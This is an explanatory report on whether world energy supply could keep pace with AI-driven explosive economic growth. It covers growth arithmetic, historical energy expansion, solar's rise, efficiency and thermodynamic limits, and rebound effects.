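# Energy Supply as a Limit on AI-Driven Explosive Economic Growth

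## What is explosive growth, and why might energy limit it?

Explosive growth means world output growing by 30% a year or more, about ten times the modern rate. Some economists and AI researchers think it could result from full automation, when AI and robots can do all the work needed for production. But production also takes energy, and the world's energy supply rose by less than 2% in 2025. If energy supply could not keep up, a fully automated economy might grow far more slowly than its AI and robot workforce would otherwise allow.

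The 30% threshold comes from Davidson (2021), *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving. Davidson asked whether gross world product, the combined output of all countries, could grow by more than 30% a year at some point before 2100. For comparison, world output grew by 3.1% in 2025, according to *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026), an annual report from the International Energy Agency (IEA).

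Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, tightened the definition by counting a year as explosive only if output exceeds 130% of its highest level in any earlier year. This excludes recoveries. An economy that loses 40% of its output in a war and then grows by 35% has only climbed back to 81% of its old peak. They also specify output as competent statistical agencies would measure it. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, instead forecasts physical output (steel, machines, kilowatt-hours) and declines to convert it into gross domestic product, arguing that the prices used to convert it would collapse once machines made everything. An economy could therefore double its physical production in a year while its measured output rose by a quite different amount.

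### The arithmetic of 30% growth

A quantity that grows by 30% a year doubles in about 2.6 years (ln 2 / ln 1.3) and multiplies by 13.8 in ten years. At 2025's rate of 3.1%, doubling takes about 23 years, and a decade of growth adds only 36%. The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026), a long-running compilation of energy data from a British professional body, estimates that the world economy has grown fourteenfold over the past 75 years. Explosive growth of 30% a year would produce roughly the same expansion in a decade.

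Models usually use a continuous growth rate instead, the g in the formula e^(gt), because it makes the algebra simpler. Annual growth of 30% is a continuous rate of 0.262 per year, and the doubling time is 0.693 divided by g. The two kinds of rate are easy to confuse, but a continuous rate of 0.30 per year is 35% annual growth, and the gap widens quickly as rates rise. At a continuous rate of 1 per year, output multiplies by 2.7 each year.

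The world economy has never grown at anything like these rates. Davidson's case for taking them seriously rests partly on the long-run record, in which growth first passed 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. After two tenfold increases, a third is at least not absurd. However, output per person in the leading economies has grown at a steady rate of about 2% a year for 150 years. In the survey of long-run forecasts that Davidson examined, every expert thought it 90% likely that growth per person would average below 5% a year to 2100, though the survey did not prompt them to think about AI. Davidson concluded that explosive growth is plausible but far from certain. Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation and explosive growth by the end of the century at about even.

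### Why automation could raise growth

The basic argument is that the supply of workers limits growth, and full automation would remove that limit. In the simplest model that Erdil and Besiroglu use, output depends on labour raised to the power 0.7 and capital (machines and buildings) raised to the power 0.3. Doubling the machines while the number of workers stays the same raises output by a factor of 2^0.3, or 23%. The next doubling takes twice as many new machines and again yields 23%, so growth from adding machines alone gradually fades. Doubling workers and machines together doubles output. Today investors cannot double the workforce, because population grows at its own pace, so extra factories would have nobody to staff them. Binder points out that this is why the United States consumes about four-fifths of what it produces and spends most of the rest on replacing worn-out equipment.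 Under full automation, workers could be manufactured from chips, motors and metal. An economy could then use its output to make more workers and machines together, get proportionally more output, and repeat the process.

The speed of this loop depends on what a machine worker costs. In Binder's example, a $30,000 robot works around the clock in place of people paid $30 an hour, so it earns back its price in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. Erdil and Besiroglu derive a condition for growth above 30% a year without technical progress. At 2023 hardware prices, and with a middling estimate of how much computation a human brain performs, an AI worker would cost about $15,000, and the economy would pass the 30% threshold if it invested a fifth of its output, which is an ordinary saving rate. The result is sensitive to the brain estimate. If the brain performs ten times as much computation, the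 economy would have to invest all of its output to pass the threshold, and Erdil and Besiroglu accept that explosive growth then looks unlikely until computing gets cheaper. They estimate that hardware prices halve about every 2.5 years.

Davidson adds a second loop through ideas. For most of history, more output fed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output further. The loop broke around 1880, when richer families began to have fewer children. AI systems that do research could restore it, and growth would then keep accelerating instead of settling at a high steady rate. Binder's argument leaves out this loop and assumes today's technology.

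Both versions need every important input to rise together. An input that investment cannot increase is called a non-accumulable factor, and labour has been the main example. Once labour can expand, the next scarcest input limits growth, and Erdil and Besiroglu name land, energy and capital as the most plausible candidates. Investment can build more power plants, but the sunlight, fuel and sites they depend on are fixed by nature. Energy could therefore limit growth because the world cannot build supply fast enough, or because it eventually runs out of energy to collect. The second limit certainly exists, since nothing physical grows exponentially for ever, but it matters here only if it arrives before growth reaches 30%.

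Erdil and Besiroglu roughly estimate the odds of such a bottleneck. Growth has sped up by about one and a half orders of magnitude since the agricultural era, and one new bottleneck appeared in that time, the slowdown in population growth. From this they get a probability of about 40% that another will appear before growth speeds up tenfold. This estimate is weak because it rests on a single event. After looking at energy and land in particular, they put the probability well below 40% and judge it unlikely that a non-accumulable factor would block explosive growth.

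### Energy, power and the world totals

Energy is an amount, measured in joules. Power is the rate at which energy flows, and one watt is one joule per second. A one-kilowatt heater that runs for an hour uses one kilowatt-hour of energy, or 3.6 million joules. National and world statistics give energy per year, in exajoules (a billion billion joules) or terawatt-hours (a billion kilowatt-hours). Dividing these figures by the length of a year gives average power, which is easier to use when thinking about growth.

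Primary energy is energy as found in fuels or natural flows, before conversion losses. The world's supply passed 600 exajoules in 2025, according to the Energy Institute, which is an average of about 19 terawatts (trillion watts). Fossil fuels accounted for 86%. Supply grew by 1.7% that year. The IEA, which compiles its own data, estimates that demand grew by 1.3%, compared with an average of 1.4% over the previous decade (*Global energy demand growth was met by diverse range of sources*, 2026).

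World electricity demand is much smaller than total energy use. Argus Media's *Solar surge halts fossil generation rise* (2026), citing figures from the think-tank Ember, reports that demand in 2025 was 31,779 terawatt-hours, an average of 3.6 terawatts. Electricity demand has been growing at about 3% a year, roughly twice as fast as total energy use.

Much of the gap between 19 and 3.6 terawatts is fuel burned directly in engines, boilers and furnaces, and much of it is wasted. In a foreword to the Energy Institute's review, Ember's chief executive writes that two-thirds of the world's energy supply ends up as waste heat, and that an electric car needs less than a third of the energy of a petrol or diesel one. An economy that ran on electricity from solar panels could therefore do the same work as today's with much less than 19 terawatts. This is why a forecast of primary energy means little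 unless its author specifies the kind of supply assumed.

Capacity figures can also mislead, because capacity is the most that a plant can deliver at one moment, not its average output. The world added about 800 gigawatts of renewable capacity in 2025, three-quarters of it solar, according to the IEA. Yet Ember's *Global Electricity Review 2026* (2026) reports that solar generation grew by 636 terawatt-hours, which is an average of only 73 gigawatts over the year. Night and cloud account for most of the difference. Even careful authors make mistakes with these units. Erdil and Besiroglu, for example, put world energy use at about 40 terawatts, roughly double the real figure. Correcting the error would strengthen their case, since a smaller starting point leaves more room to grow.

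### Ten years of explosive growth

Suppose that energy use rose exactly in step with output, from a round 20 terawatts.

| Years of 30% growth | Output (start = 1) | Average power, terawatts | Added in that year, terawatts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 | 26 | 6 |
| 3 | 2.2 | 44 | 10 |
| 5 | 3.7 | 74 | 17 |
| 10 | 13.8 | 276 | 64 |

The yearly additions in the last column would be the hardest to achieve. In 2025 the world added about 10 exajoules of yearly supply, or 0.3 terawatts. The first year of explosive growth would require adding nearly twenty times as much, which is more than all the world's power stations now produce. In the tenth year, the world would have to add more than three times today's total energy supply.

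Energy demand can grow more slowly than output, as it has in the past. Over the 75 years in which the world economy grew fourteenfold, energy demand grew sixfold, according to the Energy Institute. If the same relation held with that growth compressed into a decade, the world would need about 120 terawatts by the end, rather than the 276 it would need if energy demand grew as fast as output. That would still require adding five times today's entire energy system in ten years.

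### Energy payback time

New supply takes energy to build. The energy used to make a thing, from raw materials to installation, is its embodied energy, and the energy payback time of a power source is the time it takes to produce as much energy as was used to build it. For example:

A solar farm has an embodied energy of 10 gigawatt-hours.
It delivers 10 gigawatt-hours a year, so its energy payback time is one year.

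Payback time limits how fast a source can grow on its own energy, because the source cannot use more than it produces. If the owners of a fleet of such farms put a share f of its output into building more farms, and the payback time is T years, the fleet grows at a continuous rate of f/T per year. With a payback time of one year and all output reinvested, the rate is 1 per year and the fleet doubles in about eight months, but no electricity is left for anyone else. Explosive growth of 30% a year needs a continuous rate of only 0.262. That takes 26% of the output when the payback time is one year, 52% when it is two years, and all of it when it is 3.8 years. A source with a longer payback time cannot sustain 30% annual growth on its own energy.

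The formula tends to overestimate how fast an energy source can grow because it leaves out wear and the construction lag, the delay between committing resources to new capital and that capital producing anything. It also omits limits on factories and materials, which may run short long before energy does. However, it can underestimate growth early on, when existing coal and gas plants can supply the energy for the first rounds of solar construction. A young source can then grow faster than its own payback time allows, though this effect fades as the new source becomes larger than the old ones.

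### The sceptical and the optimistic position

Sceptics note that world energy use has grown by about 1.4% a year for a decade, and that new plants and power lines need equipment, sites and permits that cheap machine labour would not quickly provide. They argue that if energy is essential to production, an automated economy would use up the slack in its energy system within a few years and then grow no faster than its power supply, however capable the AI.

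Optimists reply that an automated workforce would build power plants along with everything else. Binder calculates that electricity generation would double about four years after AI became able to do human work, and double again two years later. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that energy use could grow about a thousandfold before reaching the limit set by the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

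## How fast has energy supply grown in the past?

World energy use has grown by about 2% a year over the past two centuries, and by 4.3% a year in its fastest decade, the 1960s. Some countries and some new fuels have grown much faster, but no major economy has expanded its whole energy supply at close to 30% a year. Sceptics expect future growth to resemble this record, but whether they are right depends on why energy grew slowly. The world may have been unable to build supply faster, or it may have had no use for more.

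### World energy use since 1820

Malanima (2022), in *World Energy Consumption*, reconstructed energy use back to 1820, counting firewood, food for people and fodder for working animals as well as modern fuels. On these figures, the world used 16 exajoules in 1820 and 451 in 2000, a 28-fold rise, or 1.9% a year. Growth was slow before 1850 and averaged about 1.6% a year over the following century. It rose to 4.1% a year between 1950 and 1970, when the use of oil and gas more than quadrupled, then fell to 2% for the rest of the century.

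The early figures are uncertain because records of firewood are poor. Malanima's total for 1820 is 28% below Vaclav Smil's. *Resource acquisition, distribution and end-use efficiencies and the growth of industrial society* (Jarvis, Jarvis and Hewitt, 2015) puts growth at about 2.4% a year since 1850, while Malanima's series gives 2.0% from 1850 to 2000. Disagreements of this size change the long-run rate by less than half a percentage point.

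Useful energy grew somewhat faster than these totals because engines and furnaces improved. Smil (2017) estimates in *Energy and Civilization* that the world converted at most 20% of its commercial energy into useful forms in 1900, and 50% by 2015. That improvement adds roughly 0.8 percentage points to the annual growth rate.

### Countries and fuels that grew faster

Britain switched to coal over centuries. Coal supplied 11% of its energy in the 1560s, half in the first decade of the 1700s and 79% a century later, according to estimates by the historian E. A. Wrigley quoted in Leslie (2025). Even at the height of industrialisation, coal output grew only 3.8% a year, from 64.7 million long tons in 1854 to 104.5 million in 1867, according to *Coal Production for United Kingdom*, a series in the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED database. British iron output grew faster, at 5.4% a year,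 from 180,000 tonnes in 1800 to 2.5 million by 1850, based on figures in Economics Observatory's *What can we learn from the role of coal*.

Electricity has grown faster than coal did. American generation rose from about 330 terawatt-hours in 1950 to about 1,860 in 1973, nearly 8% a year. China's rose from under 1,400 terawatt-hours in 2000 to about 10,000 in 2024, close to 9% a year, including about 12% a year in the first decade. World generation doubled over the same 24 years, from 15,538 to 30,995 terawatt-hours, according to the International Renewable Energy Agency's *Renewable energy highlights* (2026), so China accounted for more than half of the increase. China's expansion is the closest thing to a precedent for rapid growth at large scale.

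Energy sources have grown by 20% or more a year only in their early years. In Malanima's series, world oil use grew about fortyfold from almost nothing between 1860 and 1880, or roughly 20% a year. Solar power is now in a similar phase. According to IRENA, world solar capacity grew by 514 gigawatts, or 27%, in 2025, reaching 2,397 gigawatts by the end of the year.

| Energy supply | Period | Average growth per year | Doubling time, years |
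|---|---|---|---|
| World primary energy | 1820–1850 | 1.0% | 71 |
| World primary energy | 1850–1950 | 1.6% | 43 |
| World primary energy | 1950–1970 | 4.1% | 17 |
| World primary energy | 1970–2000 | 2.0% | 35 |
| British coal output | 1854–1867 | 3.8% | 19 |
| US electricity | 1950–1973 | 8% | 9 |
| Chinese electricity | 2000–2024 | 9% | 8 |
| World oil | 1860–1880 | 20% | 4 |
| World oil | 1900–1970 | 7% | 10 |
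| World solar capacity | 2025 | 27% | 3 |

### How energy use rises with income

Richer countries use more energy per person, but energy use rises less than proportionately with income. The income elasticity of energy use is the percentage by which energy use rises when income rises by 1%. *Energy and Economic Growth* (Csereklyei, Rubio Varas and Stern, 2014) estimated this elasticity using data on 99 countries between 1971 and 2010. It is the slope of a straight line fitted to the logarithm of energy use per person plotted against the logarithm of income per person. The slope was about 0.7 each time it was estimated, at ten-year intervals. A country with twice the income per person of another typically used about 1.6 times as much energy per person (2^0.7).

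The relationship between countries' income and energy use barely changed in forty years. Countries in 2010 used about as much energy as countries at the same income level had used in 1980. World energy intensity fell because countries grew richer, and richer countries use less energy per unit of GDP. In countries that did not grow, energy intensity tended not to fall.

If this relation held during explosive growth, and population stayed constant, 30% annual growth in output would require 20% annual growth in energy (1.3^0.7 = 1.20). Energy use would then grow 6.3-fold in a decade. Over the past 75 years, total energy grew by 2.4% a year and the world economy by 3.6%, which fits the same pattern.

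Other studies find a weaker link between income and energy use in rich countries. In *Does the income elasticity of energy demand vary*, Darandary and Mikayilov studied 111 countries over three decades and found that the elasticity declines as countries grow richer and eventually reaches zero. An earlier study by Jakob and colleagues also found no significant link in developed countries. But when Csereklyei and colleagues applied the same method to their own larger dataset, the elasticity in developed countries was 0.48, slightly higher than in the others. The result evidently depends heavily on the choice of countries and income measure. Britain's economy grew over the whole period while its energy use per person stayed flat, but too few countries have done this to change the general pattern.

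There is also some evidence that the elasticity can exceed one. Among ten European and North American countries in 1870, the richer ones used more energy per unit of output, so energy use rose faster than income. This result is only marginally significant, and Csereklyei and colleagues trace it mainly to the United States, Britain and Canada, which industrialised early and burned a lot of fuel. It may still be relevant, because an economy that spent most of its output on robots, factories and power plants could resemble Victorian Britain more than modern Britain. All of these estimates come from economies growing far more slowly than 30% a year. Csereklyei and colleagues also present theirs as a regularity in the data rather than a law.

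### The case for expecting slow growth

Even with an elasticity of 0.7, world energy supply would have to grow by 20% a year, nearly five times its rate in the 1960s. China came closest at large scale, with its electricity supply growing at about half that rate for a full generation. The sceptics infer that because energy supply has never grown this fast, even through two centuries of new fuels and machines, it is unlikely to do so in the future.

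The usual support for this view is Smil's work on energy transitions, in which a new source takes over from an old one. Smil argues that transitions are slow by nature because each source needs its own mines or wells, transport network and engines, while the old equipment still works and has already been paid for. Ritchie (2021), in *How have the world’s energy sources changed over the last two centuries?*, drew on Smil's data and found that a source has taken many decades, or even a century, to become dominant. Malanima's figures show the same pattern. Coal supplied 6% of world energy in 1820, 25% in 1870 and more than half only after 1900. Oil rose from 5% in 1920 to 27% in 1960. Natural gas passed 5% in the 1940s and was still below 20% in 2000.

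Jarvis and colleagues propose a physical reason for slow growth. As an energy system expands, its roads, pipelines and cables get longer, so moving fuel, goods and people uses a larger share of the supply. In international data, they found that the energy left for use at fixed locations, such as homes and factories, rose as primary energy to the power 0.75, so doubling primary energy delivers only 68% more energy for final use. They suggest that growth has still stayed near 2.4% a year because people make the best use of energy over a working lifetime. That rate corresponds to a timescale of about 42 years (1 divided by 0.024), which is roughly a working lifetime. This is a conjecture built around a single growth rate, and if it is correct, it gives no reason to expect the same rate in an economy run by machines.

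The American energy think-tank NCEA, which is critical of policies to replace fossil fuels, applies the point about slow infrastructure to AI in its 2025 study *The Rise of AI*. Developers often complete large data centres in two or three years, while new nuclear plants and the transmission lines for distant solar and wind farms take five to ten. NCEA estimates that AI will require 75 to 100 gigawatts of new generating capacity in America by 2030, and expects gas to supply most of it. It also predicts that the wealth AI creates will raise energy demand by more than the data centres themselves, much as the income elasticity would suggest. But the study considers only ordinary growth rates. Its estimate of the wealth AI could create assumes that US productivity growth returns to its post-war average of 2.2% a year, and the optimistic forecasts it mentions reach 4%. The mismatch it describes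 would be far worse in an economy growing at 30%.

### Did supply or demand set the pace?

The sceptics' inference depends on the assumption that past growth shows how fast the world could have expanded energy supply. If people did not want more energy at the going price, the record mostly shows how fast demand grew.

Prices suggest that demand usually determined how fast energy supply grew. If supply had lagged behind demand, energy should have become steadily more expensive. Csereklyei and colleagues report that in Sweden, one of the few countries with long price records, energy prices stayed roughly constant relative to other goods for two centuries while wages rose. They also cite a review of statistical tests of whether energy use drives income or the reverse. The review found few robust results, but one was that income drives energy use once the tests account for energy prices.

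China's experience is consistent with this. Its economy grew by about 10% a year in the 2000s, and its electricity supply grew slightly faster. American electricity use was nearly flat for the two decades before the AI boom. At least at first, this was because there was little demand for new power stations, not because American builders had lost the ability to build them. NCEA argues that the United States technically can meet the new demand from AI, and that the main obstacles are institutional and regulatory.

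Supply has at times limited growth in energy use. World oil use grew by 7.9% a year in the 1960s, 3.1% in the 1970s and 0.5% in the 1980s, after two price shocks. That slowdown had more to do with the politics of a few exporting countries than with how fast anyone could drill, so it might not happen with an energy source that most countries could build at home.

It is less clear whether energy supply limited growth in early industrial Britain. Wrigley calculated that by 1800, replacing the country's coal would have taken 11 million acres of woodland, about a third of the area of England. On that view, land had limited energy supply until coal removed the limit. However, Clark and Jacks (2007), in *Coal and the Industrial Revolution, 1700–1869*, note that other recent quantitative histories assume coal mining mattered little to the Industrial Revolution. If so, coal production would have grown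 largely in response to growth elsewhere.

History offers no clean test of how fast energy supply could grow if full automation removed the need for human labour. Every mine, refinery and power station so far has needed people to build and run it, and its energy has been sold to people whose incomes rose by a few per cent a year. Full automation would relax both limits, so the slow average growth of the past two centuries is weak evidence of a ceiling. Energy use grew by 1% a year in the three decades before 1850, and that rate proved not to be a ceiling, since growth reached 4.3% a year in the 1960s.

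Yet that acceleration took more than a century, and explosive growth would need a larger one within a few years. China's record also weakens the optimists' case. China had strong demand, a determined government and plentiful labour by world standards, but growth over a decade still reached only about 12% a year. Supply might have grown faster if demand had, but no large energy system is known to have grown faster than that.

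Smil's point about slow transitions adds less than it seems to. A source's share of total energy rises only at about the difference between its growth rate and that of the total. Oil use grew by 7% a year from 1900 to 1970 while total energy grew by 2.4%, so oil's share could rise by only about 4.5% a year, and the transition was bound to be slow. Energy supply can also grow rapidly without one source displacing another. Every energy source, including coal, reached a record high in 2025, according to Carbon Brief's *Six charts show how clean power was world’s largest source*. Ritchie answers the argument from history with Britain's fast transition away from coal, which fell from just under a third of the country's electricity in 2010 to about 1% a decade later. But this is weak evidence of how fast anyone can build new supply, because it involved closing plants in a small part of the world's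 energy system.

### What solar growth means for total energy

Solar's growth rate in 2025 was close to the explosive threshold, but solar added little to total energy supply. The Energy Institute reports that solar generation rose by 30% and reached 8.7% of the world's electricity. Renewables added 3.3 exajoules of supply, 71% of it from solar (Aris 2026, *Renewables top global energy growth for first time in 2025*). Solar's share was about 2.3 exajoules in a world that uses 600, so it contributed roughly 0.4 percentage points of the 1.7% growth in total supply.

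A source's contribution to total energy growth is its share of supply multiplied by its own growth rate. Solar supplied about 1.3% of the world's energy in 2024, so growth of 30% a year in solar generation adds about 0.4% to the total. If solar kept growing at that rate and every other source stayed constant, total energy would be growing by 10% a year after about 13 years, when solar would supply a third of it. Total growth would reach 15% a year two or three years later.

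Solar is unlikely to keep up that pace under present conditions. Capacity can keep growing by 27% a year only if annual installations also grow by 27%. As first reported, installations rose 13%, from 452 gigawatts in 2024 to 511 in 2025 (pv magazine Australia's *Global solar additions reached record 511 GW in 2025, says IRENA* (2026)). If they kept rising by 13% a year, growth in total capacity would slow to about 15% within a decade. The world would then have some 13,000 gigawatts of panels delivering a little under 2 terawatts on average, about half of today's electricity demand. Oil growth slowed in the same way, from 20% a year in its first two decades to 7% for most of the twentieth century.

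The solar record shows that an industry can multiply a manufactured energy source quickly when costs are falling and governments want it. But the pace varies widely between regions. Asia installed 514 gigawatts of renewable capacity in 2025, 74% of the new capacity worldwide, while North America installed 42 gigawatts. Both regions could buy much the same panels, so the difference must come largely from demand, policy and the ability to build. Automated labour would help with building, and perhaps with making the panels, but the growth so far has relied on human workers and started from close to zero.

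## Could efficiency replace new energy supply?

Better efficiency could sustain explosive growth for a few years, but not for a decade unless most of the growth came from things that take almost no energy to make. This is because output equals energy use multiplied by output per unit of energy.

Y = E × (Y/E)

Suppose output grows by 30% a year while energy use grows by 3%, roughly twice its recent rate. Output per unit of energy must then rise by 26% a year (1.30/1.03 = 1.262), or about tenfold in a decade. This means energy intensity, the energy used per unit of output, must fall by 21% a year.

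World energy intensity fell by nearly 2% in 2025, according to the IEA's *Demand for all fuels and technologies grew in 2025*. That matched the 2010 to 2019 average and was faster than the 1.3% a year from 2019 to 2024. Some of the gain came from solar farms replacing coal plants, because the statistics count a coal plant's waste heat as energy used. China's energy intensity fell by nearly 4% a year in the 2010s, the best record of any large economy, but the decline then slowed to 0.6% a year. Efficiency has also improved slowly over longer periods. *The Physical Economy of the United States of America* covers 135 years in which American energy use grew 37-fold and the economy almost a hundredfold, so output per unit of energy rose less than threefold. For almost a century of that period, energy use grew about as fast as GDP.

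Nearly 200 governments agreed in 2023 to aim for a 4% annual improvement in energy efficiency by 2030. Some climate scenarios assume faster improvement. *Energy efficiency and economy-wide rebound effects* (Brockway, Sorrell and colleagues, 2021) compares a range of these scenarios. In the most ambitious, final energy (energy as delivered to users) per unit of GDP falls by 5.3% a year in the 2020s. None of these rates would greatly reduce the energy that explosive growth needs.

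| Annual fall in energy intensity | Energy growth needed for 30% output growth | Energy use after ten years (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 13.8 |
| 2% (world, 2010–2019 and 2025) | 27% | 11.3 |
| 4% (target for 2030) | 25% | 9.2 |
| 5.3% (most ambitious scenario) | 23% | 8.0 |
| 21% | 3% | 1.3 |

In the table, efficiency improves with time, however fast the economy grows. If it improves because economies get richer, faster growth would bring faster improvement. The income elasticity of 0.7 implies that output per unit of energy would rise by about 8% a year during explosive growth. Brockway and colleagues also cite a study of 185 countries that found an elasticity of 0.89, which would imply only 3%. Both figures are far below 26%, so a fully automated economy would need a way to save energy that past economies did not have. It might build much better devices, switch to goods that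 need little energy, or replace human workers with machines that use less.

### Better devices and processes

Many devices on sale are much less efficient than the best available. Appliances are often half as efficient as the top models, according to the IEA's *Energy Efficiency 2025* (2025), and the best light bulbs doubled in efficiency over 15 years while minimum standards rose by 30%. New cars have become 30% more efficient since 2005 and new air conditioners 45%, according to the IEA's *State of Energy Policy 2026* (2026).

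Rapid growth would spread efficient equipment quickly. In an economy growing by 30% a year, about three-quarters of all machines would be less than five years old, so the average machine would soon be nearly as efficient as the best. Today, old boilers and lorries keep average efficiency down for decades.

However, an economy can catch up with the best equipment only once. If efficiency improves by a factor F in total, it can meet the required 26% annual rise for ln F / ln 1.262 years. Doubling efficiency covers three years. About two-thirds of today's energy supply is lost as waste heat, and eliminating all of it would triple efficiency, which covers less than five years. Insulation and lighter vehicles also reduce the amount of useful energy people need, so the total gain could exceed a factor of three, but a tenfold improvement would have to come mostly from such savings.

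There is less room for efficiency gains in making materials. Iron ore is mostly iron bound to oxygen, and separating the two takes a minimum amount of energy whatever the method. Chemists calculate this thermodynamic minimum from the difference in free energy between the raw material and the product. It is about 6.6 megajoules per kilogram of iron for pure iron oxide, and about 29 megajoules per kilogram of aluminium for aluminium oxide. The figure for aluminium is higher because aluminium binds oxygen more strongly.

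The U.S. Department of Energy (2017) compares this thermodynamic minimum with the energy a factory typically uses now, what it could use with the best existing technology, and what it might use with technologies still under development. It notes that commercial plants typically cannot reach the minimum. In an earlier analysis of steelmaking, the U.S. Department of Energy (2013) estimated that waste rock in the ore and ash in the coal add about 6% to the minimum for making iron. Dirt in scrap and air leaking into the furnace together add about 25% to the energy for melting scrap in an electric furnace.

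The best iron and aluminium plants use at most about twice the thermodynamic minimum energy, and that ratio has barely changed in decades. Going from these plants to a perfect process would therefore offset only about three years of explosive growth. Getting closer to the minimum usually requires more elaborate equipment, which takes energy to build.

Estimates of how much energy industry could still save differ. *Industry 1.61803* puts the potential saving at no more than about 27% of industry's energy intensity, and describes it as slow and expensive to achieve. Energy makes up around a third of the cost of crude steel, so steelmakers have already had good reason to look for savings. *A robust framework for estimating theoretical minimum energy requirements for industrial processes (2025)* gives a more optimistic assessment, with significant potential in ironmaking and in the production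 of ethylene, a raw material for plastics. Cheap machine labour might make some of the expensive savings worthwhile. But a 27% saving would offset little more than a year of explosive growth, and growth would soon outpace even a much larger one.

Some materials differ from iron and aluminium. Making methanol from its ingredients releases heat, so *Regional patterns of global industrial energy demands* (Kerekeš, Burdack et al., 2025) sets its minimum heat requirement at zero, although the process still consumes fuel as a raw material. Copper's energy use depends much less on chemistry than on mining, because producing one tonne of metal means processing about 200 tonnes of rock. Better crushing machines could reduce that energy use, but poorer ores would increase it.

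*The Energy Required to Produce Materials* (Gutowski, Sahni and colleagues, 2013) examines whether the world could double its production of steel, cement, paper, plastics and aluminium by 2050 while halving the energy used to make them. That would require a 75% cut in energy per tonne. If energy supply grew by 3% a year, explosive growth would require the same cut within six years, and further cuts after that.

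Recycling metal avoids most of the chemical work of production because scrap has already had its oxygen removed, but a fast-growing economy has little scrap relative to its production. If products last ten years and output grows by 30% a year, the products being scrapped equal only 7% of current production. Using less material in each product is more promising. For example, a solar panel designed to last one year instead of 25 could be far lighter. The thermodynamic minimum energy per kilogram does not limit these savings, because they come from using fewer kilograms.

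### A shift to goods that need little energy

Energy intensity also falls when an economy shifts away from energy-intensive goods. In Britain, technical efficiency accounted for about half of the fall in industry's energy intensity between 1997 and 2013, according to an estimate that Barrett, Taylor and colleagues cite. The rest came from structural change and other factors. But part of the structural change was offshoring, in which a country imports goods that it used to make. Offshoring moves energy use to other countries, so the world as a whole can't lower its energy intensity this way.

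Offshoring also helped Britain and Denmark cut their energy use while their economies grew. Brockway and colleagues point out that the world as a whole has never done this. The recent shift has been towards industry, which accounted for around two-thirds of the growth in final energy demand between 2019 and 2025. Industry's energy intensity improved by less than 0.5% a year over that period, compared with almost 2% in the previous decade.

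A fully automated economy would probably shift further toward energy-intensive products at first. In Binder's model, an economy growing as fast as possible forgoes consumer goods and services to make machinery, materials, energy and factories. Most of these take a lot of energy to produce. Production could shift to less energy-intensive products later, once people had the factories and wanted other things.

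Even then, output of products that need little energy would have to grow very fast. Suppose half of today's output uses all the energy and the other half uses none, and that energy efficiency doesn't improve. If energy supply grows by 3% a year, the energy-using half can grow by only a third in a decade. For total output to reach 13.8 times its starting level, the energy-free half must grow 26-fold, or 39% a year, and would end up as 95% of the economy. People would be many times richer, but nearly all of their new wealth would be in things like software, entertainment and advice.

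### AI and robots in place of workers

Machines might offer a further saving if they used less energy than people for the same work. A human body runs on about 100 watts, which is hard for a robot to match. But once heating, transport and manufactured goods are included, the average person worldwide uses about 2.3 kilowatts of primary energy, and a robot could easily use less than that.

This comparison is misleading because people would go on eating, travelling and heating their homes after losing their jobs. Automation would save only the energy that work requires, such as for commuting and lighting offices. The machines' energy use would be added to what people still use.

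No one can yet measure how much power a machine workforce would need, but suppose a robot and the chips that control it draw one kilowatt around the clock. One robot could work as many hours as four people with 40-hour weeks, so about 860 million robots could replace the hours of the world's 3.6 billion workers. They would draw 0.86 terawatts, about a quarter of today's electricity demand. At 10 kilowatts each, they would need more than twice today's electricity supply. Even at one kilowatt each, a workforce fourteen times as large would draw 12 terawatts.

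Purely mental work may need much less energy. Binder notes that AI is already far cheaper than people at transcription, routine translation and writing short programs. In the long run, the price has to cover the cost of the electricity, so these tasks cannot use much of it. The cost of a given level of AI ability also falls quickly each year. But total electricity use can still rise as the cost per task falls, and data centres used 17% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024.

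### The rebound effect

When efficiency makes something cheaper to run, people tend to use more of it. The owner of a fuel-efficient car may drive further, or spend the money saved on a flight. Cheaper driving also raises demand for cars, and therefore for steel and rubber. The rebound effect is the share of the expected energy saving that disappears through such responses. Stern (2020) gives the formula:

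R = 1 − (actual saving / potential saving)

If better furnaces could save a country 10 exajoules a year but its energy use falls by only 4, the rebound is 60%. A rebound above 100% means energy use rises. The economist William Stanley Jevons argued in 1865 that greater efficiency would increase energy use, an effect now often called Jevons' paradox.

Brockway and colleagues reviewed 33 studies of the economy-wide rebound effect and concluded that it may cancel more than half of the expected energy savings. Santetti (2025), in *The economy-wide rebound effect and U.S. business cycles*, found a rebound close to 100% in the United States, with savings lasting no more than three years. Other estimates vary widely. Among the studies Santetti surveys, a simulation of Britain gave a rebound of 30% in the short run and 50% in the long run. Another study applied one method to several countries and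 found 13% for Britain and the United States but over 100% for China.

Santetti's figure may be too high. His method counts a fall in energy use as an efficiency gain if changes in economic activity and oil prices do not explain it. A mild winter could look like an efficiency gain, and the return of normal weather would then look like a rebound. More than half is a safer estimate, though much of the evidence for it comes from simulations that depend heavily on assumptions about how easily people and firms can change their behaviour.

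The rebound effect makes it harder for better devices to replace new power plants, but it is less of a problem for growth. If energy supply were fixed, any energy that one factory saved would go to another, so the rebound would be 100%. Output would rise, but demand for power would stay as strong as before. The recorded falls in energy intensity already include any rebound, so the figures in the table above need no further correction for it.

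### Can value grow without physical growth?

The physicist Tom Murphy argued in 2011 and 2012, on his blog *Do the Math*, that economic growth cannot continue for long after energy use stops growing. Energy use must eventually level off on a finite planet. If the economy kept growing after that, the share of its value that comes from energy, or from anything else with a fixed physical supply, would shrink toward zero. One person could then buy the world's entire energy supply with a small part of their income. Murphy considers this absurd, since nobody can live without energy. He concludes that energy's share of the economy cannot fall below some minimum, and that economic growth must stop once it reaches that minimum.

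Economists usually reply that GDP measures what people will pay for, and no law of physics ties a dollar of value to a fixed number of joules. A better medicine can take no more energy to make than a worse one. In 2014, Paul Krugman answered a similar argument from another physicist with the example of shipping companies, which had responded to high fuel prices by sailing more slowly. Water resistance rises steeply with speed, so a ship that slows by 10% burns roughly 19% less fuel on each voyage. The company needs about 11% more ships to carry the same cargo, but it uses less fuel overall because extra capital and labour replace some of the energy.

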